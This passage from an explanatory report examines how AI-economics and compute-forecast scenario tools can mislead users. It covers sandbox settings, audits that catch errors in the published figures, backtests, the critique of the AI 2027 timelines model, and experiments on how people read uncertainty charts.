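| Half of the gap closes in about seven years | +2.8% | 24.0% |

One economist would warn of collapsing pay and the other of mass unemployment. They would be disagreeing about the labour market, though they might think they disagreed about AI. Korinek and colleagues say economists have no agreed value for this parameter. They chose the default partly because pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, when employers faced large and visible shocks.

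A sandbox also lets users combine parts of different presets. Korinek and colleagues give an example in which AI advances as in the substantial scenario but disrupts work as much as in the extreme one, while capital is slow to expand. GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, yet workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Keeping knowledge workers' income at its level without AI would use up 84% of the gain. Total labour income rises at least slightly in all three presets, so users of a read-only page would see it fall only if the builder had thought to include this combination.

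Some disagreements between users don't show up in the results. The model multiplies the share of tasks AI can do by the share of that work people use it for. A user who sets these to 30% and 40% gets 12% of all work done with AI, and so does one who sets them to 20% and 60%. The first expects capable AI that many employers ignore, and the second expects weaker AI that is widely used. Their projections for 2030 would be almost the same, but they would want quite different policies.

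### Too many settings, and too much freedom

Trying only a low, middle and high value for each of GATE's 35 parameters gives 3³⁵ combinations, or about 5×10¹⁶. Most people will change a few settings and accept the defaults for the rest. This is reasonable if the builder has picked out the settings that matter, as Epoch AI did with its four. Anthropic's five questions make the choice much easier, but a user who answers only those never considers how quickly wages adjust or capital expands.

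The middle one of three presets can look like the sensible choice, as the middle line on a chart can. Some economists who reviewed a draft of Anthropic's model thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed. Moving the presets in either direction would change the middle one.

Answers that each look moderate can combine to exceed the extreme preset. For example, someone might expect AI to master seven of the eight listed tasks, choose "50–74%" for its use, and think that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter. None of these is the highest answer available, but under the survey's coding and the model's formula, together they raise overall productivity by about 23%, compared with 13.4% in the extreme scenario.

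Users can also enter values that make the model give senseless results. The early user of the Full Takeoff Model suggested a training requirement of 3×10²⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶. This was a serious view of when AI could do all human work, but it is far below the range that Epoch AI later gave for GATE. If GATE's slider allowed this value and the other settings stayed at their defaults, about 45% of all tasks would be automatable at the start of 2025 under the formula above. The user would have to change several other settings to get a sensible starting point, and the page might not show which ones.

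Sometimes a model's formulas are fine but the program fails to solve them correctly. Epoch AI warns that GATE's results become unreliable for some parameter values because the program doesn't find the best investment path. It advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes a lot. This check is useful in any sandbox, but users who get the result they hoped for are unlikely to do it.

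The most serious problem is that users can adjust the settings until the result matches what they already believed. In the early user's second exercise, people do this deliberately, and they can learn from it if they reach the future they expect only by entering values they find absurd. But reaching it proves little, because many combinations of settings fit the same expectation. In GATE, raising the training requirement from the default to 10³⁸ FLOP and the gap fraction from 55% to 64% still leaves AI with 32% of tasks at 10³² FLOP. At 10³⁵ FLOP, AI's share is 77% with the default settings and 66% with the new ones, so matching the first figure gives a user no reason to trust either later one.

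One safeguard is to write down a value and a reason for each important input before looking at any results. Anthropic's format encourages this somewhat by putting questions about AI before the economic outcomes, but users can still go back and change an answer after seeing its effect on unemployment.

### Do users understand more afterwards?

Moving a slider immediately shows whether an input matters, but the user may still not understand why. A fair test of understanding would give one group the sliders and another group fixed charts of the same results, then ask both to predict the effect of a change neither had seen. Asking people whether they found the page helpful would be a much weaker test, since they may enjoy using it without learning much.

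Anthropic surveyed people's assumptions about AI and ran them through the model, but didn't ask what they expected for GDP or unemployment. The survey can't show whether people understood how their assumptions led to the results, but it does show problems with the inputs.

The productivity question, for instance, is about how much time *today's* AI saves on a task that suits it, but Korinek and colleagues use the answer as the productivity gain for 2030. A respondent who sees little benefit now but expects a lot by 2030 cannot express this and is counted as a pessimist.

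Answers about AI's abilities depended heavily on how the survey asked the question. Based on answers about eight listed tasks, the median knowledge worker expected AI to be capable of 71% of knowledge work by 2030. When the survey asked people about their own jobs, the median answer was 27% of working hours. Korinek and colleagues use the task-based figure. Combined with the median answers to the other questions, it gives a productivity gain of about 4.3%, while the figure for people's own jobs would give about 1.6%.

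## How can a user check the assumptions?

A user can test many of the assumptions behind the slow, base and fast paths with an explorer's published tables, a calculator and a few outside figures. *AI Economy Timelines* publishes its inputs, and its pages contain several mistakes that an outsider can find without running the model.

### Where each number comes from

The AI Economy Timelines explorer has a page that lists the inputs with their sources and confidence grades, and users can filter it by grade. The supply side alone has 173 rows, according to the project's memo on supply. "High" means that the builder took the value directly from a named source, such as a company's annual report. "Medium" means that the builder derived it from cited figures. "Low" means that the builder entered a round number as a placeholder and never replaced it. About 31 of the supply rows (18%) are low, and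 most of those are values for 2040, when the slow and fast paths are furthest apart.

On the allocation side, every value is graded "medium" and sourced to "scope defaults", which means the project itself. The memo on allocation describes the largest run's share of the leading developers' training compute as the most influential "unsourced" parameter, and AI Economy Timelines says so openly. Under the supply side's definitions, a number without a source can't be graded medium. A user who filters the table for low-confidence inputs will therefore miss this share, which contributes a factor of five to the gap between the slow and fast paths.

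A single grade also combines several kinds of weakness, which an older scheme called NUSAP records separately. Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed it in 1990 for numbers used in policy, according to *Towards a Synthesis*, which applies it to three case studies. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. According to a guide by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the assessment is an expert's judgement of how reliable the number is, and the pedigree is a systematic evaluation, on several criteria, of how people produced it.

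Two inputs to AI Economy Timelines might look like this in NUSAP form:

| | AI chips available for training, 2030 | Largest run's share of the leading developers' training compute, 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 100 million | 5 |
| Unit | H100-equivalents | Per cent |
| Spread | 20 to 400 million | 3 to 15, across the scenarios |
| Assessment | Good enough for the order of magnitude | Little better than a guess |
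| Pedigree | Median of a published Epoch AI analysis | Entered by hand, with no outside source and no fit to past data |

The assessments are judgements, and another auditor might rate the assumptions more favourably. But the chip estimate has a 20-fold spread and the share a five-fold one, so anyone who saw only the spreads would think the share was better known. The share's range is narrower because the builder picked four values fairly close together, without any measurements to base them on.

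NUSAP's users also draw a diagnostic diagram that plots each input's influence on the result against the strength of its pedigree. Influential inputs with weak pedigrees deserve attention first, and the largest run's share is an obvious candidate.

### Recomputing the published figures

The status page of AI Economy Timelines lists the gap between the slow and fast paths in 2040 as about 50-fold, but the project's table gives about 120-fold.

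The sensitivity figures in the AI Economy Timelines allocation memo offer a second way to calculate the gap. Starting from the base case, a training race multiplies the largest run of 2040 by 7.7 and rich capital multiplies it by 1.8. Inference-heavy allocation divides it by 3.5 and scarce chips divide it by 2.5. The full gap is then

7.7 × 1.8 × 3.5 × 2.5 ≈ 121.

The 50 is therefore probably an error in the text, and the underlying calculation is fine. The project's guide to the explorer ranks the input files highest and the written memos lowest, because the memos come last in the chain. When two levels disagree, AI Economy Timelines tells users to trust the higher one.

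That rule doesn't settle every conflict. For the base case in 2030, the AI Economy Timelines supply memo gives total annual compute of 1.35×10³⁰ FLOP, and the allocation memo gives 1.84×10³⁰, which is 36% more. The memos agree for 2024 and 2040. Both have the same date, so a reader can't tell which is newer. With the lower total, the base path's largest run of 2030 would be 1.75×10²⁸ FLOP instead of the published 2.39×10²⁸. Anyone who needs that figure should rerun the model.

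The supply memo also has a smaller error. The chip-constrained total for 2040 is about 25% of the base case in the text but 40% in the table.

Automated checks didn't catch any of this. AI Economy Timelines reports that its outputs pass all 53 validation checks, but the checks only confirm that each promised file exists and isn't empty.

### Comparing the first year with observation

A path's first year is the easiest to check because it is often over by the time anyone reads the forecast. The three paths for the largest training run start in 2024 at between 0.95×10²⁷ and 1.74×10²⁷ FLOP. As of September 2025, the largest run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate was Grok 4's, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The slow path therefore starts at almost twice the training compute of a model released a year later, and the fast path at about 3.5 times.

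The gap is even wider for models released in 2024. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's dataset is Grok 3, from February 2025, so every 2024 release in the dataset used at most 10²⁶ FLOP. The slow path starts at more than nine times that amount.

A user should check what the starting value is meant to measure before calling this an error. AI Economy Timelines defines it as the raw compute of the single largest run and describes it as directly comparable with the historical trend, yet on the project's own chart that trend starts about 140 times below the base path. There might be no conflict if the value covered all of a developer's runs together or measured effective compute.

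Timing could explain part of the difference, since developers may use one year's chips for a model they release the next. The Centre for Future Generations counted Grok 3, at 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP, as a 2024 run, but even then the slow path starts about twice as high as it should. A developer might also have secretly trained a much larger model. The project's builder makes neither argument and describes the 2024 value as plausible but unverified, because nobody fitted the allocation shares to past training runs. The starting values are probably too high, though public data can't prove it.

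The right correction depends on the cause of the error. Suppose the largest run of 2024 was 5×10²⁶ FLOP. If the 2040 figure is still right, the base path has to grow by 36% a year instead of 27.6%, and a user who copied the growth rate would have the wrong number. If the shares are too high by the same factor in every year, the growth rate is still correct, but every value on the path has to be divided by 2.8, including any 2040 value a user has copied.

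### Which inputs matter

A doubtful input does little harm if the result hardly depends on it. Builders usually test this by changing one input at a time and keeping the others fixed.

The results of such a test should also be consistent with the model's formula. AI Economy Timelines calculates four limits independently and takes the smallest. In the base case, chips are the tightest limit from 2037 onwards, so more money can't raise the total for 2040. Yet in the sensitivity table of the AI Economy Timelines supply memo, doubling the capital raises that total by about 40%. Either the table or the description of the model must be wrong. If the table is wrong, an economist who relied on it would overestimate what extra investment could achieve by 2040.

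Epoch AI ran a similar test on its projection of how many notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. It moved each input from its lowest value to its highest and recorded the change in the count. The number of models near the size of the largest run has a large effect at first but very little by 2030. By then, the largest runs are so far above 10²⁶ FLOP that most models over the threshold use far less compute than they do.

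The total number of models and the way compute is spread across them matter more consistently. Epoch AI tested the effect of the spread by swapping the historical pattern from 2010 for the very different one from 2017. The choice of year can change the projected counts by up to a factor of two.

Epoch AI defined its three scenarios by hardware spending and kept the spread of compute the same in all of them, even though the spread has a larger effect on the count. It explains that spending is easier to interpret as a single number. That is a reasonable choice for readers, but it means the input in a scenario's headline may not be the one that affects the result most.

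Such a ranking holds only for the output the builder tested. At a threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP, the first models appear in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median one and 2029 in the conservative one. Spending probably matters much more at that threshold, because it determines whether anyone can cross it.

Epoch AI says chip efficiency and training time have a small effect because their ranges are narrower, spanning a factor of 3 to 10. It says spending in 2030 ranges over a factor of about 300, but the scenarios' own values differ only by a factor of 33. The conclusion still holds with the smaller figure, but anyone who reused the 300 would overstate the uncertainty about spending almost tenfold.

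Changing one input at a time also doesn't show how inputs act together. In AI Economy Timelines' base case, doubling chip shipments raises compute in 2040 by only about 50%, because capital then becomes the tightest limit. Doubling shipments and capital together would raise compute further, but a user can see by how much only by changing both at once.

### Adding up the resources

A scenario can require more electricity than anyone is likely to supply, even if each of its inputs looks sensible. Epoch AI's scenarios specify only the cost of the largest cluster, but developers train many other models in the same year. In the median scenario, all the training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest run.

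Epoch AI added up the compute of every model it projected for a given year. It then calculated how many of the best chips would have to run all year to supply that compute, and multiplied that number by each chip's cost and power draw. The first version of the scenarios gave a power demand for 2030 that was too high, so Epoch AI cut the cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario and from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

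After the cuts, training in 2030 needs around 50 gigawatts in the median scenario and 700 in the aggressive one. Projections of the total power supply for all AI uses that year centre on about 100 gigawatts. For the aggressive scenario to happen, supply would have to reach the highest estimate Epoch AI found, also around 700 gigawatts, and almost all of it would have to go to training. The hardware would cost up to $13 trillion, over 10% of the world's yearly output. Epoch AI calls this scenario plausible but unlikely, but the chart doesn't show that judgement.

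Epoch AI chose $1 trillion because it kept the power demand just within that highest estimate, so fitting under the limit is not evidence for the scenario. If the estimate is wrong, the ceiling on the aggressive path is wrong too.

Users can apply the same check across two explorers before combining their figures. The base case of AI Economy Timelines has 80 gigawatts of power for AI in 2030, with 24% of compute going to training. If power is divided in the same proportion, training gets about 19 gigawatts, whereas Epoch AI's median scenario needs 50. Combining the number of models from one explorer with the electricity from the other would therefore produce a scenario inconsistent with both.

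### Scoring against outcomes

In a backtest, a forecaster applies the method to old data and compares the predictions with what happened next. Epoch AI used data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would exceed each of four high compute thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, before large language models took off, the average error was 8.5 models. Epoch AI concludes that its projections to 2030 are roughly right.

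This evidence is useful but limited. Both tests predicted the same year, and an error of five matters much more when the true count is ten than when it is a hundred. Epoch AI also simplified the method by extending the past trend in training compute instead of deriving it from hardware spending, so a user cannot use the backtest to check the spending assumptions that separate the three scenarios.

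At the start of 2027, a user can test the scenarios against the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. By then, it should have reached about 10 in the conservative scenario, 30 in the median one and 80 in the aggressive one. To compare the latest count with these figures, a user has to apply Epoch AI's definition, which covers notable models with a new training run and a compute estimate. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 count as one model, for example, because the developer made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator who counted every version separately would get a higher number and might wrongly favour the aggressive scenario.

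Undisclosed compute, by contrast, lowers the count. In 2023 the dataset had 70 notable base models, but only 44 had a known compute figure. Epoch AI based its projections on models with known figures, so they already account for some missing data. But leading developers have tended to disclose less in recent years. If 30 models that would once have had an estimate cross the threshold, but 10 of them now lack one, the count will be 20, halfway between the conservative and median scenarios. Late publication also lowers the count at first, so a count made in January 2027 will probably rise later.

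To find out why a projection succeeded or failed, a user has to check its assumptions separately from its result. Even if the count were exactly 30, the median scenario's assumptions could be wrong, because lower spending than Epoch AI assumed, combined with more models close to the largest run, could produce the same number.

### Scoring a conditional projection

Epidemic researchers have done this on a large scale. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, founded in December 2020, asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths over the following months. Most rounds had four scenarios, built by crossing two levels of one uncertain factor with two levels of another, much as a compute explorer crosses supply with allocation. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed the 14 rounds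 the Hub published.

They checked the assumptions first. If one scenario had vaccination reaching 70% and another had it reaching 80%, they checked whether the real figure fell in between. Data existed for 19 of the 28 factors, and the real figure fell within the assumed range for 14 of those 19. But in half of the rounds, new virus variants that the scenarios hadn't anticipated made the assumptions invalid, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The Hub also needed about five weeks to publish results from a set of scenarios, and it withdrew one round before publication because Omicron had arrived.

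To judge the models fairly, Howerton and colleagues then removed the weeks after an unexpected variant became dominant. From the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenarios closest to what happened, which left 31% of the original material. Wrong assumptions could therefore explain little, if any, of a model's error in these weeks.

The 95% intervals in the Hub's combined projection contained the actual number of cases 79% of the time, compared with typically about 40% for the individual models. The combined projection did better partly because the Hub preserved the models' disagreements when it pooled them. Most compute explorers rely on a single model. The epidemic results don't transfer directly to chips, but they are a good reason to distrust narrow intervals from any one builder, even for a scenario whose assumptions have held.

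Howerton and colleagues also used a score that penalises an interval both for missing the outcome and for being wide. If coverage were the only measure, a forecaster could score well by making every interval very wide.

The same separation helps explain why AI Economy Timelines' path for 2025 is so high. The supply memo puts the compute available that year at 8.6 million H100e. Epoch AI's sales figures imply that roughly 7 to 9 million were running in mid-2025, if the stock grew steadily and chips took one or two quarters to install. The supply assumption therefore agrees well with the sales figures if it describes an average over the year.

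The base case's allocation assumption does not match the compute used for Grok 4. It gives the largest run 3.1% of total compute in 2025, but Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP is about 0.5% of the supply memo's total for that year. The base path in the AI Economy Timelines allocation memo is 4.74×10²⁷ FLOP for 2025, which is 9.5 times Grok 4's compute. The difference in share accounts for a factor of about 6.4, and the remaining factor of 1.5 comes from the two memos' different totals for compute. An unpublished training run larger than Grok 4 would reduce the first factor. Better data on chip sales would not reduce either factor.

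Scoring compute intervals will take patience. The Hub had weekly figures for every state, and the world has one largest training run a year.

### Asking an outsider to read the code

A user can find some mistakes only by reading the code. AI 2027 includes a timelines model, separate from its compute forecast, that estimates when AI companies will have a "superhuman coder". This is a system that can do any programming task that a top company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model after working through its explanation and code.

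The simpler of the model's two methods extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The trend concerns the length of the tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time they take a person. The authors gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the times form a series with a finite sum:

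4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

AI can therefore do tasks of infinite length after 45 months. Titotal pointed out that this date doesn't depend on what AI can do at the start, so a system limited to nanosecond-long tasks would reach that point on the same day.

Titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that help from AI had made AI research 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had put the gain at between 3% and 30%. This exposed a bug in how the program calculated the speed-up.

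*The practical value of flawed models* praised titotal's technical investigation but considered titotal too confident about the wider philosophical conclusions. It highlighted two more of the investigation's findings. The forecasters had been showing the public a different curve from the one in their simulations. Their simulations and their curve fitting also gave considerably different dates for when AI would master an important set of test problems.

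*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of these points. Fixing the bug alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. With all the corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few small ones from the model's authors, one author's median under the simpler method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Each critic received $500 for finding the mistakes.

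They still disagreed that the model was "bad". They thought the corrected version left a substantial chance of very fast progress, and that such errors were normal in a young field. They mentioned the Full Takeoff Model, where fixing some badly mistaken parameters would apparently move the median date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030.

The forecasters now think they should have given the accelerating curve more weight than their original 45%. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth would never reach. Titotal considers an infinite horizon unreasonable and showed that two accelerating curves could fit the past data about equally well, even though one reaches infinity before 2030 while the other reaches tasks of a few months. The forecasters agree that many curves fit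 the data. An audit can find a bug or a mislabelled chart, but there are too few data points for it to show which curve is right.

The authors conceded that they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it. After the bug fix, the accelerating curve matched past data much better and the plain exponential matched it worse. They described the good match as luck.

A user can also check whether a model produced the published figure or was built afterwards to explain it. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the timelines forecast came fairly late and served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. Moving the story's events by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting. The compute forecast, by contrast, was largely finished early, and its figures went straight into the story. He said the team could adjust those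 figures somewhat without changing the story much.

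## How do people read scenario charts, and which displays help?

Participants in the experiments described here looked at climate graphs, weather forecasts, hurricane maps and bus arrival times, not compute explorers, so any conclusion about compute charts is an inference. Some inferences are fairly safe, because a bundle of lines looks much the same whatever it measures. Others fail because the original chart showed probabilities, which a slow, base and fast chart doesn't show.

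### Scenarios mistaken for models

The closest match to a compute explorer's chart is a graph of global warming from the IPCC's 2007 report. For *The unseen uncertainties in climate change*, McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti (2015) showed it to 43 people. Each of the three coloured lines shows the average result of several climate models under one emissions scenario, and the shading around each line shows how much the models differ. The gaps between the lines therefore depend on what people emit, and the width of the shading depends on how well scientists understand the climate.

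The researchers interviewed members of parliament, officials, journalists, graphic designers, academics and three climate scientists for about 50 minutes each. Only the climate scientists clearly distinguished the two kinds of uncertainty. The others tended to assume that each line showed a separate model and to attribute all the spread to the models. Some concluded that the errors were huge or that the data were meaningless.

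The 40 non-specialists could read graphs, averaging 0.76 out of 1 on tasks such as reading a temperature off a line. But the average for understanding what the graph meant was 0.29, even with the climate scientists included. Most participants knew in general terms how a scenario differs from a model, but they couldn't find the difference in the graph, and the caption and legend didn't help.

The graph has a fourth, lower line showing what would happen if greenhouse gas concentrations had stayed at their 2000 level. Many people mistook this hypothetical comparison for the best outcome available. The slow line of a compute explorer could cause a similar mistake. Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly might see it as a policy option, when in the model it results from scarce chips and a small share for the largest run.

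The participants were volunteers, and only three were experts. McMahon and colleagues also tested only one version of the graph, so they couldn't tell which feature caused the confusion.

Like the climate graph, Epoch AI's tool for counting large AI models shows three scenarios with an interval around each. A reader who made the same mistake would blame the gap between 61 and 528 models on a poor forecasting method. They might then wait for a better method, when they could learn more by watching how much companies spend on chips.

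### What people imagine inside a plain range

A plain range gives two values but doesn't show how likely the ones in between are. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies in which different people imagined substantially different distributions. The pattern of answers looked similar whether the range described a probability or an outcome.

Studies disagree about how numeracy affects the shape of the distribution people assume. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) describes an experiment by Tak and colleagues in which most people assumed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, while less numerate people assumed a flatter one. But *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* (Rinne and Mazzocco, 2013) found that highly numerate people were more likely to assume an almost flat distribution, even though their estimates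 were more accurate overall. A builder therefore can't rely on a technical audience to assume any particular shape.

People's wishes also affect how they read a range. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which motivation influenced the distribution people perceived in an ambiguous range. A company that wants a grid connection for its data centre and residents who oppose it could therefore draw opposite conclusions about whether the slow or fast figure is more likely.

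These findings probably carry over to scenarios, except that readers may have no distribution to guess. Their guess about a weather forecaster's range can be right or wrong because the forecaster usually has a distribution behind it. A scenario builder who has only slow and fast paths doesn't have one, and can at least say so on the chart.

### A range read as two definite values

Some people don't realise that a range expresses uncertainty. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) tested temperature forecasts that gave an 80% interval for the daytime high and another for the nighttime low. In one version, a bracket marked the interval, with the best forecast in the middle, and a key explained each number in simple words.

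According to Joslyn and Savelli's later review, 36% of participants thought the top of the bracket was the daytime high and the bottom was the nighttime low. They mistook a statement about uncertainty for a forecast of how the temperature would change between day and night. The researchers noticed only because they had asked for the "most likely" temperature, and some people gave an end of the bracket instead of its middle.

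The researchers then tried to fix the drawing. They used broken lines, blurred the ends, turned the bracket round, moved the key inside the forecast, added a separate line for the change from day to night, and tried a single temperature with a plus-or-minus figure. People kept making the mistake, at about the same rate in most versions. When the researchers gave the same forecast as text with no drawing, 94% of participants identified the high and low temperatures correctly.

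*Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* (Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka, 2017) also found the mistake among a wider public. It again disappeared when the forecast had no picture. Differences in numeracy explained only part of the mistake.

People who saw an interval still expected a narrower range of outcomes and made better decisions about freeze warnings than people who saw only a single temperature. Overall, decisions were about equally good with the bracket and the text, although misreading the bracket made some decisions worse.

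Experienced professionals can also misread displays. Joslyn and Savelli cite a 2019 study of a map on which stronger colour meant a higher probability of rain. A third of the professional weather forecasters who saw it thought stronger colour meant more rain.

Joslyn and Savelli suspect that people make such mistakes because one definite outcome is easier to think about than many possible ones, and because they expect to see familiar quantities. A power planner who often works with peak and minimum demand could make a similar mistake with slow and fast compute paths, reading two lines in gigawatts as the peak and the minimum. An investor could take the slow line for a guaranteed minimum. Whether people actually misread the paths in these ways is unknown, but the temperature experiments suggest that dashed lines and a careful legend wouldn't prevent it.

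Stating the main results in words seems the best precaution. But the evidence for text comes from forecasts with only a few numbers, and a sentence can't replace a chart of several paths over 16 years.

### Cones and single lines

The US National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a cone that shows where the centre of a storm may go. The centre has about a two-thirds chance of staying inside the cone, which widens because the path is harder to predict further ahead. The cone does not show the size of the storm.

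Ruginski and colleagues (2016) compared three versions of the hurricane forecast cone with a single predicted path and with a bundle of possible paths. Participants estimated the damage at a given location. With any of the cones, they expected more damage at the storm's centre later in the forecast than earlier, but with the bundle of paths they expected less.

*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) compared two ways of drawing a storm forecast. The 179 students in the study saw either a cone or a bundle of paths and judged how large or how intense the storm would be when it reached an oil rig. At the centre of the storm, students who saw the cone chose a size about 0.7 steps larger, on a nine-step scale, than those who saw the paths. Afterwards, 70% of the cone group agreed that the display showed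 the storm growing, compared with 39% of the paths group.

Only 53% of the students who saw the paths said that the forecasters became less certain about the storm's path over time, which is the main thing the display is meant to convey. Among those who saw the cone, 39% said so.

In a second experiment, Padilla and colleagues found that the drawn paths can mislead readers. They showed 43 students two oil rigs about 100 km apart and asked which would suffer more damage. The better answer was always the rig nearer the centre of the forecast. Students chose it almost every time when a drawn path crossed it, but only 64% of the time when a path crossed the other rig instead. In a repeat with 35 students who could also answer "equal damage", the second figure was 55% among those who picked a rig. The drawn paths were only a sample of the routes the storm could take, so a rig between two paths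 could still be damaged.

The mistake about storm size probably matters less for compute charts. People easily confuse the width of the cone with the width of a storm because both are distances on a map, but a wide gap between the slow and fast paths on a compute chart doesn't look like any physical object.

A more plausible problem is that readers focus too much on the individual lines. A grid operator who studies three paths for 2030 may prepare for the fast figure and overlook a value halfway between base and fast because no line passes through it. The chart gives no reason to think that value is less likely.

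Experiments on bundles of lines have had mixed results. In *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions* (2019), Toet and colleagues found that people estimating probabilities showed the smallest overall bias with a bundle, while displays that summarised the data made them overestimate the probabilities substantially. In an experiment on sea ice thickness that Joslyn and Savelli describe, a bundle gave people the impression of more uncertainty than other charts of the same data, but their decisions were no better or worse.

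Bundles like these also differ from scenario charts because an outcome is more likely where there are more lines. A weather service produces them by running its model many times from slightly different starting points, and a simulator such as the AI Futures Model could draw its paths the same way. The slow, base and fast lines in a scenario chart each reflect a choice of assumptions, so their spacing doesn't indicate likelihood.

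### Several forecasts on one chart

Readers may still treat the spacing as information. In *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025) studied how people combine conflicting forecasts. Participants imagined managing an aid budget for alpaca farms in Peru. Sending blankets on a given night cost $1,000. If they sent none and the temperature fell below freezing, they lost $5,000, so blankets were worth sending whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

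In the first experiment, 156 people had to decide based on seven forecasts. One group saw a curve for each forecast, while the other saw only the outer bounds with the space between them filled in. Sarma and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to the most and least favourable forecasts.

The display made almost no difference. People gave the most favourable forecast a weight of about a quarter in both groups. If the warmest forecast put the chance of freezing at 10% and the coldest put it at 50%, the average person acted roughly as if the chance were

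0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50% = 40%.

Participants were cautious about which forecast to believe but less cautious about when to act, and typically started sending blankets at a 31% chance of freezing instead of 20%.

A second experiment, with 142 people, kept the same outer bounds but changed the forecasts between them. Each chart had 20 curves, with 19 close together at one end and one outlier at the other. When the outlier was the warm forecast, people nearly ignored it, giving it a weight of 0.14. When the outlier was the cold forecast, the weight on the warmest forecast rose to 0.64. Sarma and colleagues estimate that 39% of the people in this group gave the dangerous outlier less than a fifth of the weight.

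People let the number of similar forecasts guide them, even though the bounds hadn't changed. This is reasonable if the forecasts are independent, but not if several forecasters use nearly the same model.

AI Economy Timelines offers a view that shows all 16 cells of its scenario matrix. Five of the 16 lines end between 2.7×10²⁸ and 3.7×10²⁸ FLOP in 2040, roughly half the base case. One builder drew all five, and they end close together partly because two of the supply cases have nearly the same total. A reader could easily mistake the cluster for agreement among forecasts.

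Sarma and colleagues suggest showing only the bounds when the number of forecasts shouldn't influence the decision. Readers are then likely to lean towards the worst case. For compute, the worst case depends on the reader, so a regulator or grid operator may lean towards the fast path, and an investor with half-empty data centres towards the slow one.

Before the main task, the participants also learned how to read the curves and did two practice questions. Visitors to an explorer rarely get this help. The researchers excluded anyone who got both practice questions wrong.

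Sarma and colleagues point out that bounds reveal less than separate forecast curves do, and they don't know whether people would trust bounds less. According to the conference abstract *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations*, some studies find that people place more trust in simple displays with one clear pattern, while others find that showing uncertainty leads to better-calibrated trust.

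People can trust a chart they don't understand, so builders shouldn't treat trust as evidence of understanding. Many of the people McMahon and colleagues interviewed trusted the climate graph because it looked scientific, even though they couldn't explain it. Joslyn and Savelli describe another study, in which people's ratings of how well they understood a graphic were largely unrelated to their actual understanding. A builder who chooses a chart by asking users which version they prefer could therefore end up with one they misread.

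### Dots and animations need probabilities

Fernandes and colleagues (2018) tested displays for people who must decide when to be at a bus stop. They compared five graphs of the likely arrival time with a single predicted time and with a short text that gave a probability. People who saw information about uncertainty made better decisions than those who saw only the single time. Two of the graphs, a cumulative curve and a *dotplot*, did best overall. According to Joslyn and Savelli, the text did about as well at some probability levels.

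A quantile dotplot, one common kind of dotplot, uses dots that each stand for an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, each represents 5%, so a reader can estimate a probability by counting. The regulator in the earlier example had about a 34% chance of facing more than 300 AI models, so about seven of the 20 dots would lie above 300.

A builder has to estimate the probabilities before drawing this kind of dot chart. Drawing one dot for each of the 16 cells in AI Economy Timelines' matrix would encourage readers to count scenarios as if they were probabilities. Similarly, one dot each for slow, base and fast would imply a one-third probability for each path.

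Animation has the same limitation. Hullman and colleagues (2015) studied charts that show one possible outcome after another in quick succession, so that viewers experience the uncertainty directly. Kale and colleagues (2019) found that these animations helped people see trends better than static charts with error bars did. If a simulator showed one random draw per frame, each outcome would appear about as often as its probability in the model implies. An animation that switched between the slow, base and fast paths at regular intervals would show each a third of the time, and viewers could easily mistake that share for the path's probability.

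Faded shading is no better for scenarios. Readers would take darker colour near the base case and lighter colour near the edges to mean that the middle is most likely, and the builder may not know whether that is true.

A sound probability may not change what people do. Joslyn and Savelli describe an experiment in which maps of tornado probabilities increased concern and protective action mainly where the chance of a tornado was above 60%. Where it was below 40%, people reacted much as they did to an ordinary warning. If people who use compute forecasts behave similarly, a grid operator could pay little attention to a 10% chance of the fast path, even if the chart is excellent.

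### Redesigning a slow, base and fast chart

Suppose a builder has drawn a conventional chart of AI Economy Timelines' paths for the largest training run. The title is "AI compute to 2040". The lines are labelled "slow", "base" and "fast" and coloured red, yellow and green, like the columns in the project's spreadsheet. Grey shading fills the space between the outer lines, and the vertical axis runs from 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP.

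The chart's title should name the quantity plotted. A title such as "Compute used by the largest AI training run of each year" makes it harder to confuse one run's compute with the world's total.

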